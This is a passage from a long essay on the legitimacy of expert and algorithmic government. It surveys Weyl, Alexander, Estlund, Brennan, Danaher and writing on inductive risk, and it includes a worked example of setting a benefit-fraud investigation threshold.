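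Weyl and six co-authors later turned the point about power into an economic argument in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021). They hold that pursuing machines that outperform people without human help tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. If developers measure success by how little help a machine needs, they will put as much money as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Microsoft, for example, invested $1 billion in one year through OpenAI to develop the language model GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. By the paper's estimate, the Soviet planning agency had roughly the same ratio of investment to employees in 1975. The comparison shows how few people directed the money, but not that they governed anybody, as the Soviet planners did.

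### Alexander's counter-examples

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander defends formal rules and also objects to how critics of technocracy choose their evidence. He complains that they always discuss the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, the purpose-built Brazilian capital Brasília, and the rebuilding of New York under the official Robert Moses. Because these examples are all failures, they cannot show how often expert schemes fail.

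To make the point, Alexander describes several other policies in the critics' language. Experts with mathematical models forced vaccination on a hostile population, and in nineteenth-century England tens of thousands of people demonstrated against it. Nine unelected judges imposed school desegregation on American communities that resisted it violently. Federal officials built interstate highways across the country with little public input. He adds coronavirus lockdowns, and also climate policy, which the United States left to democratic politics with a poor result.

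Vaccination is the strongest of these examples, because the experts overrode a large popular movement and were right. The highway example supports Weyl more than Alexander intends. Residents of many cities organised against the roads and, by Alexander's own account, the government moved some of the roads to areas with less political influence. The people harmed were socially distant from the planners, as Weyl's theory predicts.

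Alexander also argues that the failures Weyl cites do not fit Weyl's own definition. Moses had no formal training in urban planning, and nobody chose the Soviet leaders on merit. Oscar Niemeyer, Brasília's architect, did not build trial and comparison villages to see which worked better, so Brasília is weak evidence against people who do test their ideas.

He thinks that Weyl has folded five separate questions into one word:

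1. Did somebody plan the system from above, or did it evolve?
2. Does a formal rule make the decisions, or does human judgement?
3. Is the government autocratic or democratic?
4. Does expert opinion prevail, or popular opinion?
5. Do the planners consult the people whom the plan will affect?

These questions can have different answers for the same policy. Desegregation came from above and from legal experts, but it relied on judges' judgement rather than a formula. The courts also gave the Black families who brought the cases a hearing that their local governments had denied them.

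The word "legibility" can cause confusion because James C. Scott and Weyl use it in opposite senses. Scott, the political scientist whose book *Seeing Like a State* supplies many of the standard examples, asks whether planners can understand the population, while Weyl asks whether the population can understand the planners. Alexander notes that the advantages of a city like Brasília, such as short commutes and fast traffic, are easy to state, but its disadvantages are hard to put into words. Residents may be able to say only that it wouldn't feel like home. This is a problem for Weyl because a plan that everybody understands can still be bad, and the people it harms may struggle to explain why.

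### What survives the exchange

Weyl's essay had presented the rationalists, an intellectual movement to which Alexander belongs, as an extreme case of technocracy. In his response, which Alexander published as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl admitted that he had researched the rationalists' views too little and had got some facts wrong. He denied that he opposed formal mechanisms, which he has designed throughout his career, and said that he had meant the essay partly as self-criticism.

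He conceded less about the examples. His essay had included recent cases as well as the familiar ones, and he was publicly criticising a spectrum auction at about the same time. Activists had campaigned for desegregation for decades, so it was not an invention of experts. He thought Taiwan had handled the pandemic best. Audrey Tang, who helped lead its response, had spent time among Silicon Valley's rationalists and rejected their approach.

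Taiwan is harder to classify than Weyl suggests. Volunteers contributed, for example by building online maps of mask supplies. But a central command also ran strict border controls and quarantines, and the vice-president at the start of the pandemic was an epidemiologist.

Weyl's deeper answer to the second of Alexander's questions is that "mechanism" is simply the name a group gives its own way of reasoning when it wants to claim that this reasoning is uniquely unbiased and need not be held to anyone else's standards. Weyl does not refute Alexander's more modest claim that a short rule limits how accurately anyone can aim a bias.

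Alexander's complaint about selection still applies, because Weyl's newer cases are also hand-picked and neither writer counts successes and failures. The five questions also still apply, because evidence against autocratic planning is not evidence against admitting students by examination.

Weyl's argument about social position also holds, and the highway example strengthens it. Alexander has a partial answer on timing, because a trial can expose a failure before it becomes a disaster. But Weyl had already objected that trials are small and short, and that some development projects succeeded in trials and then failed on a large scale.

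The two men agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Alexander trusts short rules because everybody can inspect them, which is a kind of legibility. But once a rule is in place, Alexander wants it to bind, so that influential people can't plead a special case, while Weyl wants the people it affects to be able to object in their own words and get it changed.

### Older explanations of expert failure

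Parts of Weyl's case are old, and he cites both Hayek and Scott. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in 1945 that even an honest and capable planner would fail, because much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and temporary. No statistic records, for example, which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why the price rose. A planner would have to gather the same facts from all of them before the facts went out of date.

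The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned about which questions experts take over. In essays from the 1960s, he distinguished technical questions, about how to reach a given goal, from practical questions, about how people want to live together. He argued that governments increasingly justified themselves by economic growth and stability, and so presented practical questions as technical ones that citizens had no reason to discuss. He also rejected the division of labour that Sætra would later propose, in which politicians choose the goals and experts choose the means. He thought politicians and experts had to keep informing each other, because people revise their goals when they learn what is possible and what they would have to give up.

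Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) examines what happens when a state acts on its own simplifications, and it opens with German forestry. Officials in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries wanted revenue from timber, so they counted usable wood and ignored the rest of the forest. Foresters then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first planting did very well, but later ones grew poorly, partly because the foresters had damaged the soil by clearing undergrowth and fallen wood, which the officials had not counted.

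Jeffrey Friedman, an American political theorist, thought the main difficulty was prediction. In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), he argued that a policy's effects depend on how people interpret it, and that their interpretations depend on ideas that vary from person to person and that experts cannot reliably know. One of Weyl's examples illustrates this. After the Second World War, economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and governments used the pattern to manage employment. But in the 1970s both were high at once. The economist Robert Lucas argued that businesses had learned to anticipate the policy and changed their behaviour. Friedman's argument is also a problem for Weyl, because ordinary citizens cannot predict how millions of strangers will respond either, so consulting them may not supply the missing knowledge.

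### The artificial state and the technocratic paradigm

Some recent critics think rule by machine has already begun. The historian Jill Lepore published *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* in August 2026. Szalai's review of the book, *Rule by automation*, quotes Lepore's definition of the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations". This is close to Danaher's algocracy, but the definition includes the machines' owners.

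Jill Lepore said in an NPR interview, *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), that most of this happened by accident. The pollster George Gallup used to send people to knock on doors, and the later switch to telephoning was more efficient and seemed harmless. By the 2010s, in her account, technology entrepreneurs had come to see themselves as more powerful than nation states and accountable to none of them. According to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she believes that a handful of billionaires now steer a system that appears to run itself.

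Lepore's history describes another way for values to enter government, without anybody choosing them. A state that adopts many small efficiencies may end up putting efficiency above consent, although no minister proposed it. For the early decades, this supports the mildest charge in the critique, that values are unavoidable, better than the charge of self-interest. Lepore also makes the charge of concealment. According to Szalai, she thinks power is now protected by the belief that machines know what people cannot, as it once was by the divine right of kings.

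Her evidence is open to the same complaint that Alexander made about Weyl's. A reviewer quoted in Book Marks' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, a collection of critics' verdicts, finds her history selective and the institutional questions unanswered. She told NPR that the remedy was for citizens to deliberate face to face. That would help a town debate its priorities, but a benefits agency would still have to choose which of several million claims to check.

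Catholic critics trace the fault to an attitude toward the world. In his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*, a formal letter of papal teaching, Pope Francis called this attitude the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating whatever one encounters as material to control and use. He argued that it had spread from technology into economics and politics, where people came to accept every technical advance that promised a profit without asking what it did to human beings.

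His successor, Leo XIV (2026), applies the same concern to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He says technology is not inherently evil. But he says it is not neutral either, because it comes to resemble the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. Weyl concentrates on designers, while Leo also includes investors, regulators and users, so a government that buys a biased system shares responsibility with the company that built it.

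The Church also teaches that moral questions have true answers, a claim many critics of neutrality would not accept. A Catholic can therefore argue that technocrats want the wrong things even when they have all the facts.

The word "makers" can cover both the workers who help build a system and the companies that direct them. Interviewed about the encyclical in the National Catholic Register's *'A Hopeful Document'*, the Catholic scholar Umbrello draws attention to the people who label data and moderate content for chatbots. Most are young, and most are women in poorer countries. They look at disturbing material for hours, often for very little money, so that the chatbot sounds friendly. They do some of the most important work on these systems, but the companies that employ them decide what counts as friendly.

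### Missing knowledge and hidden values

Hayek and Friedman mainly argue that experts lack knowledge they need. Habermas and Leo mainly argue that expert methods contain undeclared value judgements, and Weyl makes both arguments. The two claims are easy to confuse, but better AI might supply the missing knowledge and still leave the value judgements undeclared.

In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi address both rule by experts and rule by algorithm. They compare AI to markets and bureaucracies rather than to a mind, as Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues did in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). Markets summarise goods as prices, bureaucracies summarise people as categories, and language models summarise enormous amounts of text as statistical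 patterns. Every summary discards information, and the loss can help some groups and hurt others.

Farrell and Shalizi are partly hopeful about the problem of missing knowledge that Hayek described. No one in a large organisation has all the knowledge that its members hold between them. Papers in a Nebraska field office, for example, might be valuable if somebody combined them with statistics from Florida and national data from Washington. Once these records are machine-readable, language models can go a long way towards combining them, which would ease the problem.

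They expect the remedy to be incomplete. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which makes them do worse in rare situations, and a model may not flag a situation as rare. An official can rethink what the policy is for when an odd case comes up, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned. The political scientist Daniel Berliner made a similar point in 2024 about software used in public consultations, which found the common themes well but tended to miss the unusual comment that told officials something new. This weakness may shrink, since current models can read every comment individually and look for unusual ones on request.

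Some knowledge will be missing however good the model is. Chinese provincial officials have long manipulated the economic statistics on which their promotion depends. Farrell and Shalizi expect these officials to manipulate the documents an AI reads if their superiors start to rely on its reports. In authoritarian states, people who are afraid to protest also leave little data from which to predict unrest.

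Even perfect knowledge would not settle what to do. Some researchers expect advanced AI to replace emotional officials with systems that weigh trade-offs dispassionately. Farrell and Shalizi reply that optimisation offers no objective way to weigh goals that have no common measure. They cite the Work Projects Administration, which employed jobless Americans during the Depression and had to choose between projects that would stimulate the economy and projects that would help unemployed people immediately. An AI might have predicted exactly how many jobs each project would create and when, but somebody would still have had to decide how much hunger to accept that winter in exchange for future jobs.

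Knowing what people value does not settle how to weigh their conflicting wishes. A supporter of AI rule could answer that people's values are facts too, and that a machine could learn them through surveys. But even if a survey showed that 60% of citizens preferred immediate relief, their answers would not establish how much the wishes of the other 40% should count, or whether a majority may decide how long a hungry minority should wait.

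Undeclared values can also survive in a system that works well. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load, which benefited honest traders on all sides. But the owners of the grain elevators could buy good and poor wheat separately and mix them until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, so they kept a gain that the farmers thought was theirs. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect citizens to have the same trouble describing what an AI system is doing to them. Their complaint would be even harder to prove if the system kept meeting its official targets.

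## The case that being right gives no right to rule

If a government's experts always reached the right answer and openly stated every value they relied on, Weyl's complaint about blind spots would no longer apply to them. Some political philosophers would still object that knowing the right answer to a public question does not entitle anyone to impose it.

A surgeon who is certain that a patient needs an operation must still get the patient's consent. The American philosopher David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, points out that a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, not from the doctor's knowledge. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its right to rule needs some other basis, and expertise is a tempting one.

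### From expert to boss

Estlund distinguishes a state's authority from its legitimacy. A state has authority if its commands create a moral duty to obey, and legitimacy if the process that produced those commands makes it morally permissible to enforce them. A state might have the power to jail people who refuse to pay a tax, but it lacks authority if its demand creates no duty to pay, and it lacks legitimacy if jailing them would be wrong.

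He then sets out the argument for rule by the knowledgeable in three premises.

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how anyone made them.
2. A few people know that standard better than the rest.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else.

Many democrats attack the first premise, saying that a political decision should be judged only by whether the procedure was fair. Estlund replies that a coin toss is perfectly fair, since it gives everyone the same influence, namely none, and costs much less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept laws chosen that way, so people must expect voters to do better than chance.

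Estlund also grants the second premise, at least for the sake of argument. The premise does not imply that anyone is infallible or that people can agree on who the wise are. It is also compatible with equal respect, because upbringing and education can affect a person's moral judgement without affecting how much respect that person deserves. His case doesn't depend on whether moral experts exist, which is disputed.

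Estlund rejects the third premise, and calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he imagines the economist Bryan Caplan arguing that economists should have more votes because they know best. Estlund then applies the same argument to Catholics. If whoever knows best may rule, then Catholics may rule everyone if their doctrine is true, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to be convinced that it was. Most people would reject this, and Estlund thinks rule by economists is no better.

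### The acceptability test

Knowledge could justify power only together with some further principle. Estlund's principle is, roughly, that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification acceptable from all qualified points of view. Someone who thinks that one race should rule the others will reject a justification based on equality, but Estlund gives that objection no weight because the view behind it is not qualified. A mistaken view can still qualify, however. Estlund thinks that even if the pope knew God's will, this would not justify forcing atheists to live by Catholic doctrine.

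Estlund does not say exactly where the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable objectors lies, which leaves the test open to abuse. A supporter of AI rule could dismiss anyone who distrusts a well-tested machine as unreasonable. He answers critics who call any such boundary elitist by noting that, without one, a Nazi could veto every justification. That is a good reason to have a boundary, but it does not help anyone decide where to put it.

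Estlund thinks that no claim that some citizens are wiser than others will pass the test. Educated people might share a bias that does more harm than their education does good. Caplan's research on voters had allowed for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund replied that these are only the factors people have learned to check for, and that others may come to light. If this doubt is reasonable, even if it is mistaken, the experts' claim to know better cannot justify their rule to the person who doubts it.

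Democracy might seem to fail the same test, since reasonable people can also doubt that majorities decide well. Estlund agrees that a majority rules the minority on each decision. But giving some citizens more votes also places the others under them formally and permanently, and he thinks this extra subjection needs its own justification.

He requires democracy to do better than chance, and better than any other arrangement that passes the test, but he does not claim that it finds the best answers. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer who privately believes that a convict is innocent should not open the cell, because a proper trial binds people even when the jury is wrong. It would not bind them if juries decided at random.

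In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) tries to explain how democracy can have authority over citizens who never agreed to it. He argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an arrangement, the arrangement has authority over you as if you had consented. A defender of AI rule could likewise argue that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a machine that governed far better than people do. Estlund would have to reply that reasonable people can doubt that the machine governs better. That reply is strong when people disagree about what counts as a good result, as with taxation, but weaker when anyone can check the machine's record, as with predictions of whether defendants will return to court.

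*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to rule by experts do not apply to rule by machines. A machine belongs to no social class, for instance, and Sætra counts it in favour of AI rule that everyone would be equally excluded from policymaking. The paper still opposes AI rule, on the ground that a people needs the opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement together. On this view, a country that abolished slavery on a machine's instructions would have done the right thing without achieving much. Estlund's worry about permanent subjection would also still apply if a company owned the machine, since the company's staff and shareholders would have a kind of control that other citizens lacked.

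Expertise and democracy may also be less opposed than Estlund supposes. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a representative democracy that works well already produces a form of rule by the more knowledgeable, and that this form escapes Estlund's objections. Their argument supports electing capable people, but it gives little support for installing an expert or a machine without an election.

### Brennan's right to competent government

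Jason Brennan, another American philosopher, accepts Estlund's first two premises and his acceptability test, but thinks universal suffrage is more unjust than a system that bars incompetent voters.

Brennan (2011) begins his argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* with examples of bad juries. One jury ignores the evidence and convicts, another relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. He argues that the state should not enforce these verdicts, even if the defendant happens to be guilty. The same jury's good decisions in many other cases would not justify enforcing its verdict, because the defendant's own life and freedom are at stake in this one.

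Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have their lives, liberty or property put at risk by incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. He applies this to elections, where voters also choose rulers for people who voted the other way and for children and resident foreigners who could not vote. If most voters choose out of ignorance or racism, he argues, they wrong everyone who has to live with the result.

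Brennan denies that his argument commits the expert/boss fallacy. He replaces Estlund's third premise with what he calls an anti-authority tenet, the claim that ignorance, incompetence or moral unreasonableness about politics can justify denying a person power over others. He compares this to licensing drivers, where a test keeps bad drivers off the road without giving good drivers authority over anybody.

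In practice, Brennan has in mind requiring people to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates before they can vote. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the exam would not meet Estlund's test. Someone who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of a clever and reasonable sister may vote well and still fail the exam.

But voting ages have the same fault. They exclude some capable seventeen-year-olds, which most people regard as a minor injustice. Brennan thinks a well-run exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, whereas universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. He also expects the exam to produce better policies, though he admits that a governing party might rig it. He suggests trying it first in one American state, such as New Hampshire.

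The comparison with juries is weakest on who does the screening. Lawyers for both sides can question a dozen jurors, and a higher court can overturn the verdict. An exam for millions of voters would let whoever wrote it choose the electorate, as southern American states did with their literacy tests.

Brennan's argument also supports AI rule less than it first appears to. He says that disqualifying some people from ruling does not settle who should rule, or whether anyone should. His principle also concerns how each decision is reached, so a machine with an excellent average record would still wrong a claimant whose case it decided on an irrelevant detail. To know whether that had happened, someone would have to understand how the machine decided.

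### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher centred his 2016 argument on that understanding. He models the argument on Estlund's, with algorithms in place of the wise few, and begins by distinguishing two complaints about government by data.

One worry, hiddenness, is that organisations collect and use people's data covertly and without their consent. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep customers' data for up to two years, because it seriously interfered with private life. Danaher is more concerned with opacity, where people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision. A state could get everyone's consent to use their data and still make decisions that nobody understood.

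He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. If only results mattered, torturing witnesses would be excusable if it produced more accurate verdicts. But a respectful procedure is not enough if it leads to disaster. His procedural argument about algorithms is that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing people's opportunities to do so.

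Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. People used to store similar goods together, so a worker could learn where things were. Amazon instead had an algorithm put each item wherever there was space. This saved time and reduced waste, but workers could no longer find anything without the algorithm's directions. They knew what the system was for but could not have run it themselves. He fears that governments will gradually reach the same position as they adopt more of these useful systems.

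Danaher argues that people who are each other's moral equals should be able to examine and challenge the factors that a coercive system uses, though they need not understand every line of code. In his view, taxpayers need to know more than that the software picks out probable tax evaders. He sees three obstacles to this: companies and governments keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems produce rules that their own programmers cannot explain, and each new algorithm depends on many others.

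*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that the problem may be smaller than it looks, because many systems use simple models such as decision trees, and researchers have promising ways to explain particular outputs of the complicated ones. This reply is fair for bail scores but weaker for an AI that makes policy.

#### The cost of resisting

Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. Tax agencies are short of staff, and software can find signs of evasion across more records than officials could read. The recovered tax pays for public services. Algorithms also help electricity grids make better use of renewable power.

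The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can also make decisions fairer by protecting minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He suggests that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that expects human officials to favour it. Danaher does not endorse this, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers could reduce them. Anyone who wants to get rid of the systems therefore has to weigh the loss of understanding they cause against the revenue, and possibly the more equal treatment, they bring.

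#### Fitting people back in

It would be better to keep the systems and restore people's part in them, and Danaher considers several ways to do this.

Human review is the most familiar safeguard. A European directive of 1995 gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But reviewers cannot assess reasoning they cannot follow. If the law allowed only systems that specialists could follow, courts and citizens would have to rely on those specialists, who would become the new ruling experts. Many reviews also do not examine the algorithm. The British caseworkers who check benefit advances without seeing the score can correct a wrong decision about a claimant, but they learn nothing about why the model selects certain people.

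Danaher also discusses drugs or implants that would improve people's thinking. These might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but he doubts that even the most gifted person could follow a system that sorts billions of pieces of data. Others propose that citizens use cameras and sensors to watch officials, just as officials watch them. This would give citizens more evidence about what officials did, but it wouldn't explain what the algorithms did.

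Danaher's most practical option is to give everyone an AI assistant to interpret the government's systems, which chatbots have since made much more feasible. Most people could not build their own assistants, so they would depend on whoever built them. Danaher also finds a discouraging lesson in chess. When he wrote, teams of people and computers played better than either alone, but the strongest players were not the best partners because they overruled the computer too often. If citizens likewise did best by deferring to their assistants, they would get good advice about public decisions but contribute very little to them.

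Joining human minds directly to the machines might solve the problem of understanding, but Danaher considers this highly speculative. It might also leave no separate individuals whose participation could matter. He thinks the most promising answer is a legal right to review combined with some form of enhancement, but he is not confident it would arrive in time.

### Whether opacity is enough

Danaher treats people's inability to understand a system as itself a threat to legitimacy. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues instead that such opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations that rulers owe the public. A minister who hides the reasons for a decision, for example, may break a duty to answer for it.

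Volkov then argues that algorithmic rulers do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense. If so, the standards by which we condemn a secretive minister apply with somewhat less force to an opaque machine. He argues that people who find rule by algorithm illegitimate, as he thinks most would, therefore need a different explanation of why. He does not conclude that such rule is legitimate.

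The argument matters most for a government in which no person is responsible for decisions. Today's systems have operators, who have duties. A benefits agency that cannot tell a claimant why it stopped a payment has arguably failed in its own duty, whether or not a machine can have duties. Volkov's and Danaher's accounts lead to much the same conclusion in such cases.

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should contain. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm's inner workings matter less than whether it can help people understand why its decision is correct. A claimant might care little how a model found a discrepancy if the agency can show that two payslips do not match. Giving people this kind of justification would be a large improvement on many present systems and easier to achieve than full transparency.

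The philosopher Seth Lazar holds that power must be used wisely, in the right way and by the right people. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that showing a decision to be justified addresses only what was decided. The matching payslips therefore cannot establish who was entitled to make the decision, which was Estlund's question.

Steingrüber and Baum think that critics should put less weight on authority and more on coercion. In their view, the best non-instrumental case against letting experts choose an AI's values is that some people would thereby illegitimately coerce others. They list what the critics would have to show:

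- that the choice of values can really coerce the people who use the AI
- that this coercion would be illegitimate
- that a democratic process could justify it
- that rule by experts could not avoid the wrong in some other way.

The first of these is hard to show for a chatbot that people can stop using, but easy to show for a system that can cut off a person's income. The others are still disputed, and the third puts the burden on democrats to show that a vote would justify the coercion and not merely spread the responsibility for it.

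### Approval and authorisation

The public seems to make a distinction close to Estlund's. In Round 9 of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that consults people around the world about AI, asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries about democracy. Of these, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when CIP asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide for them, while 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues and to decide for themselves.

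Participants were firmer still about the most serious decisions. Even assuming that AI would decide more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never set the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. That assumption removes the most obvious reason for refusing. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that people should decide because they are the ones affected.

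Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide community matters for them, so many participants apparently disliked handing the decision to anyone, human or machine. They didn't show much faith in existing politics either. In CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers seven earlier rounds, 58% said they trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, although only about 34% trusted the companies that make AI.

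CIP warns that Round 9 was not a nationally representative poll. It recruited participants through Prolific, an online service that finds people for research. Of these participants, 67% were under 35, and as a group they were more urban and more comfortable online than the general population. Older people and those without reliable internet access might answer quite differently, so the figures are better evidence of how some people reason than of what people worldwide want.

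Even a representative sample would not settle who may rule. Estlund uses "democracy" to mean that the people subject to laws actually authorise them together. Someone who answers a survey gives an opinion about a hypothetical system but does not decide who will run it, how long it will stay in power or how to remove it, just as a patient who tells a pollster that surgeons are skilled has not agreed to an operation. The 1,103 respondents also cannot authorise a system on behalf of everyone else.

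Unfavourable answers are not binding either. An unpopular elected government, for example, may still collect taxes. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* considers the more ambitious idea that everyone an AI system affects could help set its values. This might make the process legitimate whether or not it found the morally correct answer. But the process would need to be a decision procedure, with rules known beforehand for turning people's answers into policy and a way for people to change the result later.

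## Can technical choices be separated from value choices?

Even if the public had a fair procedure for choosing an AI system's goals, the people building the system would still have many smaller decisions to make. Sætra's plan, in which the public sets the goals and a machine finds the means, works only if those decisions are purely technical. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about the similar question of whether scientists can do their job without making ethical judgements.

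### How much evidence is enough

Nobody in that debate denied that scientists have values. They choose which problems to study, and they have the same prejudices as other people. The philosopher Heather Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that earlier philosophers accepted the influence of culture and personality on how a scientist comes up with an idea, but held that only reason and evidence should count in justifying it.

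Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values also enter the justification of hypotheses, because part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject them. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist who reports that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should be very sure, while an inspector who passes a batch of belt buckles can be less sure because a faulty buckle does little harm.

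Philosophers now call this inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each error would be.

Researchers who follow a statistical convention still make a value judgement about how much risk of error to accept. They often use a 5% significance level, which means accepting a one-in-twenty risk of announcing an effect where there is none. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about such figures. A researcher who uses 5% out of habit takes the same risk when testing a drug for a lethal dose of poison as when testing belt buckles for defects. Rudner thought scientists would be more objective if they stated these judgements openly, because otherwise they would make them without noticing.

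### A threshold for fraud

Algebra makes Rudner's point exact. Suppose a model gives each benefit claimant a probability p of fraud, and an agency decides whom to investigate. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, in which the agency investigates an honest claimant, and C_FN the cost of a miss, in which it fails to investigate a fraudulent one. For simplicity, assume correct decisions cost nothing.

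If the agency investigates, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Investigating is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should flag everyone whose probability exceeds 0.2. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8.

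Now suppose there are 10,000 claimants, and the model sorts them into three groups.

| Claimants | Probability of fraud | Expected frauds | Expected honest claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 20 |
| 800 | 0.4 | 320 | 480 |
| 9,000 | 0.05 | 450 | 8,550 |

A threshold of 0.2 flags the 1,000 people in the top two groups. Half of them are innocent, and the agency misses 450 frauds. A threshold of 0.8 flags only the top 200, of whom a tenth are innocent, but the agency misses 770 frauds. The lower threshold catches 320 more frauds and puts 480 more innocent people under investigation. The model and its predictions are identical in both cases, so more accurate statistics about these claimants cannot show which threshold is right.

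The example also gives some support to expert rule. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.4 flags the same 1,000 people, so a legislature would not have to agree on exactly how much worse a missed fraud is than a false alarm. It would only have to decide whether a missed fraud is more than one and a half times as bad and, if so, whether it is less than nineteen times as bad. Real scores are more evenly spread, so there are fewer wide ranges in which the choice of threshold makes no difference.

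However, a real agency needs more than two costs. Missing a fraud of £20,000 is worse than missing one of £20, and an investigation that delays payment does more harm to someone without savings. Accounting for each of these differences requires another value judgement.

The harm an error does also depends on what happens to the people the model flags. The Dutch national benefits office uses a model to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), more than 1,800 parents had accepted this help by June 2024. A false alarm does a parent little harm here, so a low threshold makes sense. But the Dutch Court of Audit found that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. If they use those notes against parents, false alarms do more harm and the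 threshold should rise, even though nobody has changed the model.

### Reporting only the probability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. He pointed out that the same finding has many uses, and that a mistake is more serious in some than in others. A batch of medicine might be safe enough for cattle but not for infants, and the chemist who tests it may not know who will receive it.

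Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.4 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4, and so has decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey answered that being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's own confidence. He seems right on this point, since otherwise nobody could be 70% confident of rain without first settling whether 70% was the correct figure.

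Jeffrey's division of labour suits machines better than it suits people, because a risk model produces a number for every case, while a scientist may have only a vague sense of how likely a hypothesis is. The British model for benefit advances already compares a score with a threshold, so a minister could set that threshold in public and leave the scoring to technicians.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argued that scientists make value-laden choices before they calculate any probability. Her main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists judged whether slides of rat liver showed tumours, and experts who examined the same slides in different years disagreed about some of them. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting them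 as healthy risks letting a dangerous chemical through.

In Douglas's view, values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they can never take the place of evidence.

Her argument applies to the 800 claimants in the middle group. Their probability of 0.4 might come from 800 similar past cases, of which investigators recorded 320 as fraud. Suppose 200 of those 320 were ambiguous, such as people who reported a new job three weeks late. If whoever wrote the instructions for recording cases had classed these as honest mistakes, only 120 frauds would remain and the probability would be 0.15. None of the 800 claimants would then be investigated, even though the minister's threshold of 0.2 had not changed.

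#### Hedging

In 2013 the German philosopher Gregor Betz defended the ideal of value-free science with a modified version of Jeffrey's reply. He accepted that scientists face uncertain choices about data and models, but argued that they can hedge their reports until their claims are beyond reasonable doubt. They can, for instance, give a range or state what follows from a given assumption. Nobody then needs to weigh the consequences of error for such a claim. The statistician in the fraud example would report a probability of "0.15 to 0.4, depending on how you classify late reports".

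This is good advice, and it would have shown the minister the choice about late reports, but it has two drawbacks. First, the range includes the threshold of 0.2, so the minister still has to decide what to do with 800 people and now has less guidance. Second, a range wide enough to cover every defensible way of handling the data may be useless, and an expert who narrows it has to judge which possibilities the minister can safely ignore.

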